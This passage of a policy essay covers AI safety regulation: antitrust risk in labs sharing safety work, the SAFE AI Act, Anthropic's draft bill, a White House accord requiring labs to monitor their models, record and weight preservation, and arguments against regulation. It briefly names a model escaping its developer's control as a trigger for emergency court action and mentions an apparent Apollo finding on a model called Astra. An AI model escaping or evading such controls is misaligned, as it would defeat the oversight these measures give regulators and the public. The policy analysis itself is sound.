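Sharing safety research carries much less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by federal officials that companies could properly share technical information about cyber threats. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has invited labs to bring him specific concerns. New guidance could reassure labs, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill that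 would protect legitimate work on AI security.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks that companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption want protection from competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that labs didn't need a waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

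Ferguson's suspicion has some basis in other industries. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had been meeting to discuss pollution technology. Labs that met to discuss safety could similarly agree to do only enough testing to avoid embarrassment.

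A law that required every lab to test its models would remove the need for labs to agree among themselves. Three members of Congress outlined one such law, the SAFE AI Act, in November. It would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

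Anthropic's draft bill has a narrower emergency power. According to Baker Botts, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This would protect labs from officials acting on vague worries. But the evidence about a new model is often inconclusive, and a finding like Apollo's on Astra would probably not persuade a judge.

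### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then checks the system, and a committee of independent directors makes sure the company fixes any problems.

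As written, the accord gives its auditor a more useful job than the Illinois auditor has, because the accord's auditor must judge whether the controls work, not just whether the lab has complied with a disclosure law. The accord's timetable is also faster. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

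But the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't require anyone to slow down. A lab that expected to gain $3 billion by cutting a test short would lose only some reputation by breaking its promise. The promise might still have some legal force, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent audit would risk such action when the FTC was already investigating the industry.

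### Records, archives and work with no buyer

Audits and lawsuits depend on records. California's SB 53 lets a lab black out sensitive parts of its published safety documents, but the lab must keep the full text for five years. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators first passed in 2025 would have also required labs to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for five years after a model went out of use. Legislators then rewrote the act to follow SB 53 more closely, so the final version probably requires much less.

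The EU AI Act requires companies to document how they trained and tested each general-purpose model. If a company is based outside the EU, its EU representative must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market.

SB 53 and the EU AI Act require labs to keep documents, but neither requires them to keep a model's weights, so preservation still depends on voluntary promises like Anthropic's. A lab could delete a model on the day it retired it and keep a complete file of tests that nobody could repeat. The EU law also largely exempts research on a model before it goes on the market, so it doesn't require a record of most abandoned experiments. California requires large labs to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but those summaries wouldn't include an experiment that was merely puzzling.

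Lawsuits sometimes give labs a reason to preserve models and their output. American courts expect a company to keep relevant evidence once it can foresee being sued, so a lab that deleted a model after a serious accident could face penalties. In 2025, a judge hearing a copyright case by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. Lawsuits don't create this incentive when an experiment produces a strange result but hurts no one, because nobody sues over it.

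A government could require labs to deposit the weights of every model they retire, just as British publishers must send the British Library a copy of every book they publish, however badly it sells. At the prices used earlier for a model with 1 trillion parameters, storing 200 such models would cost about $110,000 a year, and enough processors to run two of them continuously would cost another $700,000. Security would probably cost more than either, because an archive holding every lab's weights would be a very attractive target. It would be safer to leave the weights with the labs and require them to run a retired model when an approved researcher asks.

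The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent for such a right. It lets approved researchers demand data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks to society. Shayne Longpre and colleagues made a more modest proposal in "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024), asking labs to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. That would help with models still in service, but researchers can't test a model that the lab has switched off.

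Public money is the usual way to fund research that no company can profit from. The US National Science Foundation has given $9 million to a project that lets academics examine the inner workings of large open models they couldn't afford to run. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, with several partners including Anthropic, announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. That is less than Anthropic spends in a day on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude. Such funds can support careful work on open questions, but not at the scale of the newest models unless labs also provide access and hardware.

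### The case against regulation

Safety rules can delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. After Congress required proof in 1962 that new drugs worked, the number reaching American patients each year fell by more than half. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones, though economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused. If an AI model could speed up medical research, delaying it by a few months might cause deaths, and nobody could identify the people who died because of the delay.

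Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA, a technology trade group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little idea of what a safety audit for a handful of labs would cost.

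The industry's argument about inconsistency is better. Matt Schruers, the trade group's president, says that differing state rules weigh most heavily on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A single national standard would solve this, but it could override the stronger state laws. A Utah legislator on the same panel objected to a proposed three-year ban on new state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The latest plan for the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would override only state laws weaker than the bill. That would protect the audits in Illinois but leave companies with more than one set of rules.

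Regulation can also help large firms by burdening their smaller competitors more heavily. A $5 million audit would cost a lab that earns $500 million a year 1% of its revenue, but would cost Anthropic less than 0.01%. "Privacy and Market Concentration" (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) provides evidence of this effect. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology providers, and the market for those services became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

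Most of the AI safety rules try to avoid this by exempting small developers. Anthropic's proposal would apply only to companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or have an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. This exemption answers much of Ferguson's objection, because a start-up wouldn't need an audit to enter the market. But it doesn't help a company that has just crossed the threshold and has to compete with labs a hundred times its size.

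The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. If American labs are six months ahead, a rule that delays them once by two months leaves them ahead, but one that delays every new model by two months lets a rival that ignores it catch up after three models. A country can require foreign companies to meet its standards before they sell there, as the EU does, but it can't easily stop its residents from downloading open weights, and it can't control how a foreign lab trains its models.

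Rules that protect whistleblowers or require labs to report incidents and preserve records barely slow training, so fear of foreign competition is a weak argument against them. It is a much stronger argument against long mandatory pauses, which would need some agreement with China and a way for each country to verify the other's compliance.
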